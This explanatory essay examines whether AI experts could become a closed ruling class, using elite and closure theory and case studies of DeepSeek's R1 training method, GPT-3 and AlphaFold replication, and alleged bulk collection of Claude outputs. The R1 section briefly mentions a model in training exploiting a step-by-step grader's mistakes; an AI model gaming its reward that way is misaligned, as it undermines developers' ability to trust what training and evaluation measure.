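# The spread of AI know-how and the prospect of a ruling class of AI experts

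## What a closed class of AI experts would need

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. In 2026, a small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. The know-how behind a frontier model (the methods, the data recipes and the practical skill of the people who build it) is separate from the model itself. A company can release a model to the public without sharing the know-how, or lose the know-how while keeping the model private.

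Some writers expect the people who build or control frontier AI to become a ruling class, a group that holds decisive power in a society, keeps others out and retains its position over time. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) wrote that fear of machines escaping human control had drawn attention away from the human elite that AI may bring to power. He presented the worst form of this as unlikely but catastrophic. The usual objection is that the know-how spreads. Researchers change employers, rivals rebuild secret methods within months, and laboratories publish papers and release models that anyone may download. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a group of experts would have to keep under its control to become a ruling class. Political theorists and sociologists have studied that question for more than a century, mostly in relation to landowners, capitalists,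 managers and doctors.

### Elites, and who enters them

The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued in *Elementi di scienza politica* (1896) that every society has a small class that rules and a large class that obeys. He thought the small class succeeds because it is organised and can act together, while members of the majority face it one at a time. He also thought ruling classes tend to become hereditary in practice, regardless of the law.

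His contemporary Vilfredo Pareto, an economist turned sociologist, started from ability. He proposed grading people in every line of activity by their results and calling those with the highest grades its elite. *The circulation of elites* (2025), an unsigned blog text, quotes his example of chess players, who can be ranked exactly by the matches they have won. But chess players as a group have no appreciable influence on politics, so Pareto separated a governing elite from a non-governing one. AI experts may likewise lack political influence, since a person can be among the best in the world at training models and have no more say in government than a chess grandmaster.

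Pareto also thought that no governing elite lasts. He believed in a "physiological" law of decline, as the New Statesman (2017) recounts, and saw replenishing the governing elite as the limited role of everyone outside it. This replacement of some members by others is his circulation of elites. On the reading in Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026), heredity, nepotism, educational privilege and the co-opting of talented outsiders all fail to stop the decline in the long run. A ruling class can therefore exist even when people move in and out of it. Able newcomers may strengthen an elite, and AI laboratories could rule while steadily taking in young researchers.

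*The Managerial Revolution* (Burnham, 1941) defines a ruling class in terms that one can check against facts. Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, describes a ruling class as a group with two privileges. It has more control than the rest of society over access to the instruments of production, such as land or factories, and it receives preferential treatment when society distributes what those instruments produce. Control of access means the ability to keep others away from the instruments, which police and courts enforce in complex societies. Feudal lords had this control over land, and capitalists had it over industry, trade and finance. Individual lords died or married out and new men gained titles, but the class remained the same as long as the structure did.

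Burnham added that those who control access usually grant themselves the larger share, so the easiest way to find the ruling group is to see who gets the biggest incomes. He allowed that control and high income may not go together for brief periods. An AI researcher on a very large salary may be an example, since the employer owns the machines and can withdraw access in a day. Carvalho's scenario fits the definition more closely, though the power in it belongs to companies. He imagined an AI sector able to deny a country or a disfavoured firm the applications it depends on, and compared the effect to a national strike.

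Burnham expected managers to succeed the capitalists, and he defined them narrowly as the people "actually managing, on the technical side, the actual process of production" (quoted in Partisan Review, 1942). He excluded engineers and scientists as "merely highly skilled workers" (quoted by the Marxist critic Tsur, 1943). In his view, skill alone did not qualify anyone to rule. American Affairs' *James Burnham's Managerial Elite* explains that he pointed to the master artisans of the Middle Ages, who needed more training than the typical capitalist but never ruled because of it. He thought managers were indispensable because they coordinated very large systems. He also expected them to use their command of education to control, within limits, who could join them.

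Applied to an AI laboratory, this would give power to the people who direct the whole enterprise, not to the specialist who improves one training method. Partisan Review objected that in the wartime economy of the United States, the financier Bernard Baruch was advocating "managerial" policies while William Knudsen, a manager by trade, stayed loyal to capitalism. The objection matters here too, because people who share an occupation do not necessarily act in its interests.

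### How a group keeps others out

Sociologists use the word "closure" for the ways a group keeps outsiders from the source of its advantage. The idea goes back to Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* appeared after his death in 1920. Weber observed that when people compete for something scarce, some of them use a visible characteristic of their rivals, such as language, religion or descent, as a reason to exclude them. Once the group has closed, its members share an interest in keeping it closed, and they seek rules or laws that will make their monopoly permanent.

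The British sociologist Frank Parkin argued in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979) that modern societies exclude people mainly through property and credentials. Property law lets a factory's owner keep others from using it, and credentials keep people without the right examinations out of medicine or law. Unlike surgeons, programmers don't need a licence to do their work, which includes training AI models. Property law does protect a laboratory's secrets, but those secrets, like the machines, belong to the company, so the experts' employers hold the field's strongest means of exclusion.

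A group can also keep outsiders out if its knowledge is hard enough to pass on. In a 1970 study of French university hospitals, Jamous and Peloille divided professional knowledge into a technical part, which practitioners can turn into rules and teach, and an indeterminate part, which rests on judgement, experience and personal talent. A profession whose work is largely indeterminate can claim that only its own members are fit to do it or to judge it. As more of the work is codified, outsiders can learn it, employers can divide it among cheaper staff, and the profession loses exclusivity. Licensing can keep a profession closed even after its knowledge is codified. Anyone may buy a surgery textbook, for example, but the law restricts who may operate. A group without licensing has less protection once its knowledge is codified.

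### Galbraith's scarcity principle

None of this explains why control of one thing gives power over a whole society while control of another gives a comfortable living. In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith (1967) complained that economists had studied at length how land, labour and capital combine in production but had hardly asked why power goes with one of them at a time. He answered, "Power goes to the factor which is hardest to obtain or hardest to replace." In economic terms, this is the factor with the least elastic supply at the margin, the one whose supply grows least when its price rises.

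He supported the rule with history. Until about two centuries before he wrote, most production was farming. Labour was abundant and cheap, and simple tools required little capital, so a man with land could get both. A man with some capital and the means to hire labourers could not get land so readily, and landowners therefore ruled. Then the Americas, South Africa and Australia supplied plenty of new land, while railways, iron and textile machinery needed vast amounts of capital. Whoever had capital could now get land and labour, but a landowner could no longer count on getting capital. Political power shifted as a result, and by the middle of the nineteenth century the landed families in the British Parliament were giving way to industrialists who wanted cheaper food and lower wages.

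Galbraith thought that a third shift was under way, from capital to organised talent. The large corporations of the 1960s funded most of their investment from their own savings. In *Man and the multitude*, a lecture given in February 1967, he said that companies' internal savings had supplied nearly three quarters of the previous year's capital investment. Companies now had the money they needed, but they could not easily assemble a working body of engineers, scientists, planners and sales specialists, which he named the technostructure, or replace one they had lost. Unlike Burnham, he included engineers, but he placed power in the organisation rather than in any person within it.

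Galbraith's text complicates the comparison with an AI laboratory in two ways, although his argument seems to fit very well at first. The first is that scarcity, he wrote, can come from a natural shortage, from somebody's effective control over supply, or from both. Land in feudal Europe was scarce for both reasons. Because land gave power, noble families had laws made that kept estates within the caste, which made it scarcer still. Scarcity without such control tends not to last, because it leads people to look for new supply. Europe's shortage of land set off the search for more that ended the landowners' supremacy.

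The other complication is capital. Galbraith conceded in a footnote that when savings fall short of the demand for investment, a company's managers must defer to banks and sometimes give them power over decisions. The rise of the technostructure thus depended on cheap and plentiful money. Frontier AI needs a great deal of capital for chips, buildings and electricity, and a laboratory that cannot pay for these from its own earnings is in the position Galbraith treated as the exception.

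The economics blog Digitopoly (2017) judged, fifty years on, that Galbraith's worries about unchecked corporate power had been largely wrong. His son James K. Galbraith admitted in a 2007 foreword to the book that his father had not anticipated the industrial collapse of the early 1980s, when interest rates of 20 percent put finance back in charge, but argued that the decline of particular firms does not prove that corporations never had the power. That collapse is evidence against Galbraith's belief that the shift to organised talent would last. It is weaker evidence against the scarcity principle, because capital had become scarce again and power moved back towards those who could supply it.

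### Four conditions

Together these theories yield four conditions for a durable class of AI experts. The know-how must be scarce, and its holders must be able to keep others from acquiring it. The know-how must also give them power without making them depend on someone else's resources. Finally, their advantage must outlast one generation of models and one generation of people.

A closed class of AI experts would need to control the supply of its skills. If a skill is rare only because it is new, high pay draws in students and it stops being rare. That control is hard to maintain, as in a cartel, because members gain individually by undermining it. A laboratory gains by hiring a rival's researcher, and a researcher gains a reputation by publishing. AI experts could keep outsiders out only if they gave up such gains, or if employers and governments forced them to.

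Galbraith's comparison of land and capital suggests a test of independence. AI experts pass it if they can obtain chips, electricity and money more easily than the owners of those resources can obtain experts. A company that owns data centres holds the power if it can assemble a competent team in a few months, but much of the power lies with the team if its members can resign together and find backers within a week. Burnham's engineers fail this test, and so do Pareto's chess players. The result for AI experts may change with the price of chips or the number of trained people.

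A leading model may stay in front for a few months, while a career lasts decades. A group can therefore keep its position even if it loses every secret it has, provided its members always find the next one first. Its position depends on the lag between the first model to reach a level of capability and a follower's model that reaches the same level. A six-month lag that recurs with every generation of models could sustain a class, at least if six months is long enough to be useful. A single six-month lead would not be enough unless its holder turned it into something more lasting. As with Burnham's feudal lords, the individuals may all change so long as the positions remain.

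### How developers make a frontier model

Three kinds of work go into a frontier model: pre-training, post-training and the experiments that precede and accompany both.

In pre-training, the developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months over an enormous collection of text, computer code and other material. The computing power used to train, test and run a model is called compute. The basic procedure is public knowledge, but developers need know-how to decide which documents to keep, in what proportions to mix them, how to design the network so that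 it learns more from the same compute, and how to keep thousands of chips working together when some fail every day.

Pre-training produces a model that can continue any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers change its behaviour by training it on examples of good answers, then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check results in mathematics and programming, and the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on this to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Good reinforcement learning requires skill in writing problems of the right difficulty, designing checks that the model cannot satisfy by a trick, and recognising when more training on one ability begins to damage another.

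A full-scale run costs too much for trial and error, so researchers also test ideas on small models and use the results to estimate what will happen at full size. Many ideas fail, and some work in a small model but break down in a large one. A laboratory that has done this for years has a record of what not to try, which outsiders cannot see in a finished model.

The work contains both parts that Jamous and Peloille found in medicine. An algorithmic insight, a technique or design idea that improves an AI system, often fits into a paragraph. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down, includes recognising early that a long run is going wrong and guessing the cause. Their balance matters a good deal for closure, because an insight spreads as soon as somebody states it.

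### How know-how leaves, and how far it gets

Know-how can leave a laboratory through people, through publications, through the outputs of its models and through released weights.

AI know-how spreads most fully when researchers change employers, because they take their tacit knowledge with them, including what they remember of failed attempts. Contracts and trade-secret law can stop them from taking documents but cannot make them forget what they know. Still, each researcher knows only part of the work and usually joins one new employer at a time. A paper reaches all its readers at once and conveys insights well, but its authors can leave out the data recipe or the details that make a method work at scale.

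AI abilities can spread through model outputs, a channel that older professions hardly had. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, though its developer does not learn how the stronger model's makers produced them. A company may also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and adapt this open-weight model, but without the training data or the record of experiments, they could not necessarily build its successor.

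A closed class of AI experts would depend on their know-how staying scarce, and only its spread to the general public would undermine that scarcity. If the know-how spreads to a rival laboratory, one company loses its monopoly, but the experts as a group lose nothing and may gain, because two employers now compete to hire them. If it spreads to another country, it can end one state's lead and create a second group of experts under a different government, which may prompt both governments to guard what they have.

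The channel through which know-how spreads does not determine who can use it. Anyone can read a paper on a public website, but a reader without large amounts of compute cannot use it to build a frontier model. Evidence from fast followers is limited for a similar reason. A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's level soon after the leader, usually at lower cost. Its success shows that secrecy did not hold against that developer, but the follower may be a well-funded company with a few hundred specialists, so its success is little evidence of what a university or a small firm could do.

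### Four answers

People who doubt that AI experts could become a ruling class most often argue that know-how spreads too fast. By the time a group could use a secret to gain power, its rivals would know the secret too.

Others reply that AI know-how spreads only within a small circle. A method can move quickly among a handful of laboratories without reaching anyone else, and competing companies can still form a class, as competing landowning families did.

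On a third view, power lies with the owners of compute, and the experts are their well-paid employees. A partial test is to compare what models achieve with the compute used to build them. Carvalho expected extreme concentration if advanced AI continues to require both large capital expenditure and proprietary knowledge, but he thought this depended on how easy and cheap it is to catch up with the leading models. Even if catching up were easy, in his view, elites who no longer need other people's labour could still dismantle democratic institutions, however much AI companies compete.

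A short lead may be enough. A developer only a few months ahead might use that time to gain an advantage that followers cannot erase by copying its model, for instance by using its AI to work on the next generation of AI.

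## How DeepSeek rebuilt the method behind OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released o1, a new kind of model, and kept its training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek, a much smaller company in Hangzhou, released a model that scored about as well in mathematics and competitive programming, and published its method. The short gap is some evidence that know-how spreads too fast for a closed class of experts to form, but DeepSeek started with many advantages that most other organisations lacked.

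### From Q* to R1

Both models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps, often with checks and second attempts, before answering. In November 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had a project code-named Q*, which some employees considered an important advance because of its results on mathematics problems. Outsiders learned little more than the name. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats Q* as the early form of o1 and puts the period of secrecy at ten months.

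OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the details. It also hid the model's chain of thought and showed users a summary, so rivals could not simply collect the reasoning and train on it. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method.

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. That month DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, its reasoning model, with a paper and open weights. R1 came four months after o1-preview and about fourteen months after the first reports of Q*.

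DeepSeek published the training algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Training with it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent, a useful gain but much smaller than the one that came with R1. DeepSeek may not have rebuilt OpenAI's method exactly. OpenAI has never published how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the two methods match.

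### How the training works

DeepSeek's researchers started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only gone through pre-training. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they gave it 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. A computer can check every answer. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

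For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems it ran the code against test cases. Another reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its final answer, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the others in its group. The result is the answer's advantage, A:

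A = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 4 = 0.1875, which is about 0.433. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make text like the first answer more likely and text like the other three less likely.

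A right answer therefore gets a larger advantage when the question is hard for the model. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. With DeepSeek's groups of 16, a lone right answer has an advantage of almost 3.9. When all the answers are right, or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the group contains no information about which answer to prefer. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of GRPO, excludes such groups from training.

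Large advantages could push the model too far in one step, so the algorithm has two brakes. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each group, GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The clip function holds ρ within a range around 1, which limits how much the algorithm can gain from one answer. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. In one stage of R1's training it set ε to 10, because a lower value hurt performance and a higher one risked instability. Finding a setting like this takes experiments, even though it fits on one line.

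The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second neural network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This network is usually about as large as the model in training. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings and almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was that it used less memory and compute, which mattered to a company with limited chips.

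DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, about 5.3 million in all. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers grew longer, and the model increasingly went back over its own reasoning. The word "wait", almost absent early in training, became common after step 8,000.

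Guo, Yang and colleagues call this change "self-evolution" in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. But according to the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

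R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and ran reinforcement learning again. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples. A final round of reinforcement learning used other models to score how helpful and harmless the answers were.

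### How close R1 came

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December version of o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
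| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, % correct | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Practical programming tasks, % correct | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts, % correct | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in programming contests, but o1 was well ahead on recall of facts and on practical programming. Older test questions may have leaked into the training data, so the 2025 AIME, which postdates that data, is a fairer check. On average, o1 solved 12.0 of its 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied with o1 and a Google model for first place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by blind public votes, once the ranking was adjusted for differences in style.

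Estimates of DeepSeek's lag range from four months to more than eight, partly because they measure different things. The four-month estimate covers the time from o1-preview to R1, which is the right interval for measuring the lag in method. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He was judging general ability, and R1's weak recall of facts suggests that a broad comparison would show a longer lag than one based on mathematics alone.

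Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single additions and multiplications. It puts o1's training at about 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much, but calls this a "speculative guesstimate". The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that the later training added relatively little computation.

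If the estimate is roughly right, a follower matched the leader in mathematics with about a tenth of the training compute, which counts against the view that whoever owns the most compute must win. But according to the essay, many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated, and laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, which a comparison of finished models leaves out.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

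DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The papers and their appendices give the reward rules, the settings for each stage, the number of questions of each kind and the prompts.

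The researchers also describe two approaches that failed. In one, a model graded each step of the reasoning, but they found it hard to define a step, and the model in training could exploit the grader's mistakes. The other searched through possible continuations, as the Go program AlphaGo does, but text allows far too many of them. Publishing failures like these can save a rival weeks of work.

DeepSeek kept back most of the data. Guo and colleagues offer "data samples". A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* announces the release of the post-training data but prints "xxx" where the address should be. DeepSeek describes V3's pre-training data as 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from web pages and e-books, but does not list the pages or books. The code it lists runs the model but does not train it. Media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs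 of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied.

DeepSeek described its method well enough for others to use it. Within days of the release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect on a small scale. They spent less than $30 training a model with 3 billion parameters to play an arithmetic game, and it began to check its own attempts. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* described a wave of research that aimed to understand, improve and beat DeepSeek's models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who peer-reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that replication attempts by other laboratories suggested the method worked without OpenAI's outputs, though he could not be certain that DeepSeek had used none.

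AIME is much harder than a game, so DeepSeek's own trials with other developers' models are a better guide to what a small team could expect. DeepSeek used the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model scored 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 training steps with the method, while a model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6. A small team could make some progress with the method, but it could make more, at lower cost, by training on a stronger model's answers.

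### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. The paper described the method, which was mostly a much larger version of what OpenAI had done before, so rivals had little to discover. Replication was still slow. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, formed to reproduce GPT-3, but the largest model it produced, in early 2022, had 20 billion parameters. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a larger model than GPT-3 in December 2021 but kept it private. In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy that it described as comparable in performance.

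DeepMind presented results from AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, at a scientific competition in late 2020, but at first said little about how it worked. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing the system within seven months.

In these cases, secrecy delayed followers less than the need to assemble resources did. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than volunteers and universities could afford. The academics who pursued AlphaFold 2 already knew the biology and needed much less compute. R1 fell somewhere in between, since the reinforcement learning was fairly cheap but the base model was not. Three cases cannot establish a rule, particularly as all three are replications that worked and people seldom write about the ones they abandon.

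### Why it helps to know that a method works

Epoch AI suggests that once one laboratory shows that something can be done, its competitors put more effort into doing it themselves. It calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the runner Roger Bannister, who in 1954 ran a mile in under four minutes. Some people had thought that impossible, but other runners soon did it too.

AI labs don't have enough chips to test all their ideas. Suppose a large experiment costs $1 million and would be worth $5 million if it succeeded. If managers think it has a one-in-ten chance, the expected return is $500,000 and they should reject it. If a rival's product persuades them that the chance is one in two, the expected return is $2.5 million and they should go ahead, even though they have learned nothing about how the rival did it. Knowing that a solution exists also gives a team a reason to continue after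 its first attempts fail.

In announcing o1, OpenAI showed its rivals that reasoning models were possible and named reinforcement learning as the method. Alibaba had released a reasoning model by November 2024, before DeepSeek's R1, and it scored 50.0 per cent on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests. According to Epoch AI, several laboratories followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

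Knowing a rival's method saves a follower only part of the work. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood the method on the day of its release would need to train a model, perhaps for three months, while the leader moved on. The company would usually also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs.

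### What DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought large numbers of AI chips for its own trading research, so DeepSeek had money and hardware before any of its models became famous. Its researchers were young and paid less than those at the leading American companies. Three of the four core contributors to *DeepSeekMath* did the work as interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

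The R1 paper has more than 190 authors, 18 of them core contributors, and its list of contributions shows how specialised the work was. One person proposed GRPO, two others refined it, and another proposed the loose setting for ε. Separate groups handled the mathematics and programming questions, and six people built the software that ran the training. Any of these contributors could have explained the general idea to a competitor in an afternoon, but no one person did all the work.

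The published cost of R1 is $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 more to train R1, plus some chip time to prepare data. The figure covers only the last step of development. It excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which had cost DeepSeek about $6 million according to Scientific American.

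The base model mattered most. With models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made the answers longer and more repetitive but brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Large gains appeared only with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had built the two largest itself. In late 2024, a company therefore needed a strong base model, several hundred advanced chips and a team that could run them to do what DeepSeek did. Perhaps a few dozen organisations in the world had all three, and most were large technology companies or well-funded start-ups.

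After January 2025, more organisations could try to repeat the final stage of training, since anyone could download V3-Base as well as R1. A start-up or a university group with a few hundred thousand dollars could rent the chips, although it would have to collect its own questions and write much of the software. Most people lack the hardware even to run R1. DeepSeek's sample instructions are for 16 H800 chips, and the smaller models that fit on an ordinary computer are weaker.

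DeepSeek has continued to release model weights. It updated R1 in May 2025, combined reasoning with its general-purpose models in V3.1 that August and V3.2 in December, and moved to V4 in 2026.

Leading companies can also use what DeepSeek publishes. Epoch AI argues that a company with ten times the compute can adopt a method like GRPO and keep its compute advantage. Buck guesses that, for information relevant to AI safety, people inside frontier companies are about two and a half months ahead of well-connected outsiders. He suspects that companies have fewer secrets as important as o1's than they once did.

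## The use of Claude's answers to train rival models

In DeepSeek's trials, a small model improved more when trained on R1's answers than when trained with the published method. Companies that sell access to AI models supply such answers to their customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect, in bulk, answers from its Claude models and improve competing models with them. A laboratory that kept its researchers, papers and weights to itself could still lose part of its advantage this way.

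### Two meanings of distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its technical meaning in a 2015 paper. In their version, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. Suppose the teacher has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.03. Call the teacher's probability for a word p and the student's q. Training reduces

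loss = −Σ p × log q

where the sum runs over all the words. The loss is lowest when every q equals its p. The student learns the right answer, how sure to be of it, and that Sydney is the likeliest mistake.

Companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. If the model answers "Canberra", the customer receives that word without the probabilities behind it. Training a student model on the word alone treats its probability as 1 and all the others as 0, so the student gets no information about the teacher model's uncertainty or its second choice. The customer could estimate the probabilities by asking the question a thousand times and counting the replies, but this works only for one word and not for a long answer, because the teacher will almost never write the same page twice. Because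 APIs don't provide the probabilities, outsiders cannot carry out distillation in its technical sense, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

People now use "distillation" more loosely, for training a model on text that a stronger one wrote. Lambert prefers to call this synthetic data, and thinks it may be the most useful method researchers have for day-to-day improvements. Laboratories use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Universities also adopted it early, training Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites this precedent in defence of the Chinese companies. Sellers' terms of service forbid customers to use the answers to build competing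 models, but Lambert knew of no action against any smaller developer.

The most valuable text is the chain of thought, since it shows how the teacher model reached a result. Google at first showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models but later hid it, as OpenAI had done with o1. Lambert thinks the reason was probably fear of distillation.

### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns differed considerably in size and purpose. In the table, an agent is a model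 that works through a task in many steps with software tools.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What it sought, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grades for other answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use; coding; data analysis; computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
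| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

Anthropic has "high confidence" in these attributions and says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But it described its evidence without publishing the records. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the accused companies and used the allegations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune the next day, in *Anthropic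 claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits. Many readers had little sympathy for a company that had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

OpenAI had made similar complaints about DeepSeek since R1 came out, and DeepSeek had denied them. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, security researchers at Microsoft noticed in 2024 that people they linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and disguised their requests by sending them through third parties.

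Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains allegations against seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported in February for three companies. It attributes 23 million to Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It also alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so some of the text came from customers who did not know where it would end up.

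### How much the answers are worth

Lambert assumed that each exchange in the February figures contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax's combined 16.4 million exchanges would total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compared this with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used in post-training Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on. The alleged total is 7.5 to 20 times as large, and he thought it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

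Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories. It helps a lot when a developer has no good training process of its own for a skill, but little otherwise. Using the answers is also a research problem, because those from a particular teacher model sometimes make the student model worse for unexpected reasons. Any one teacher's advantage is also temporary. Claude was unusually good at working as an agent in early 2026, but Lambert thought other models would be about as good within months, as had already happened in mathematics.

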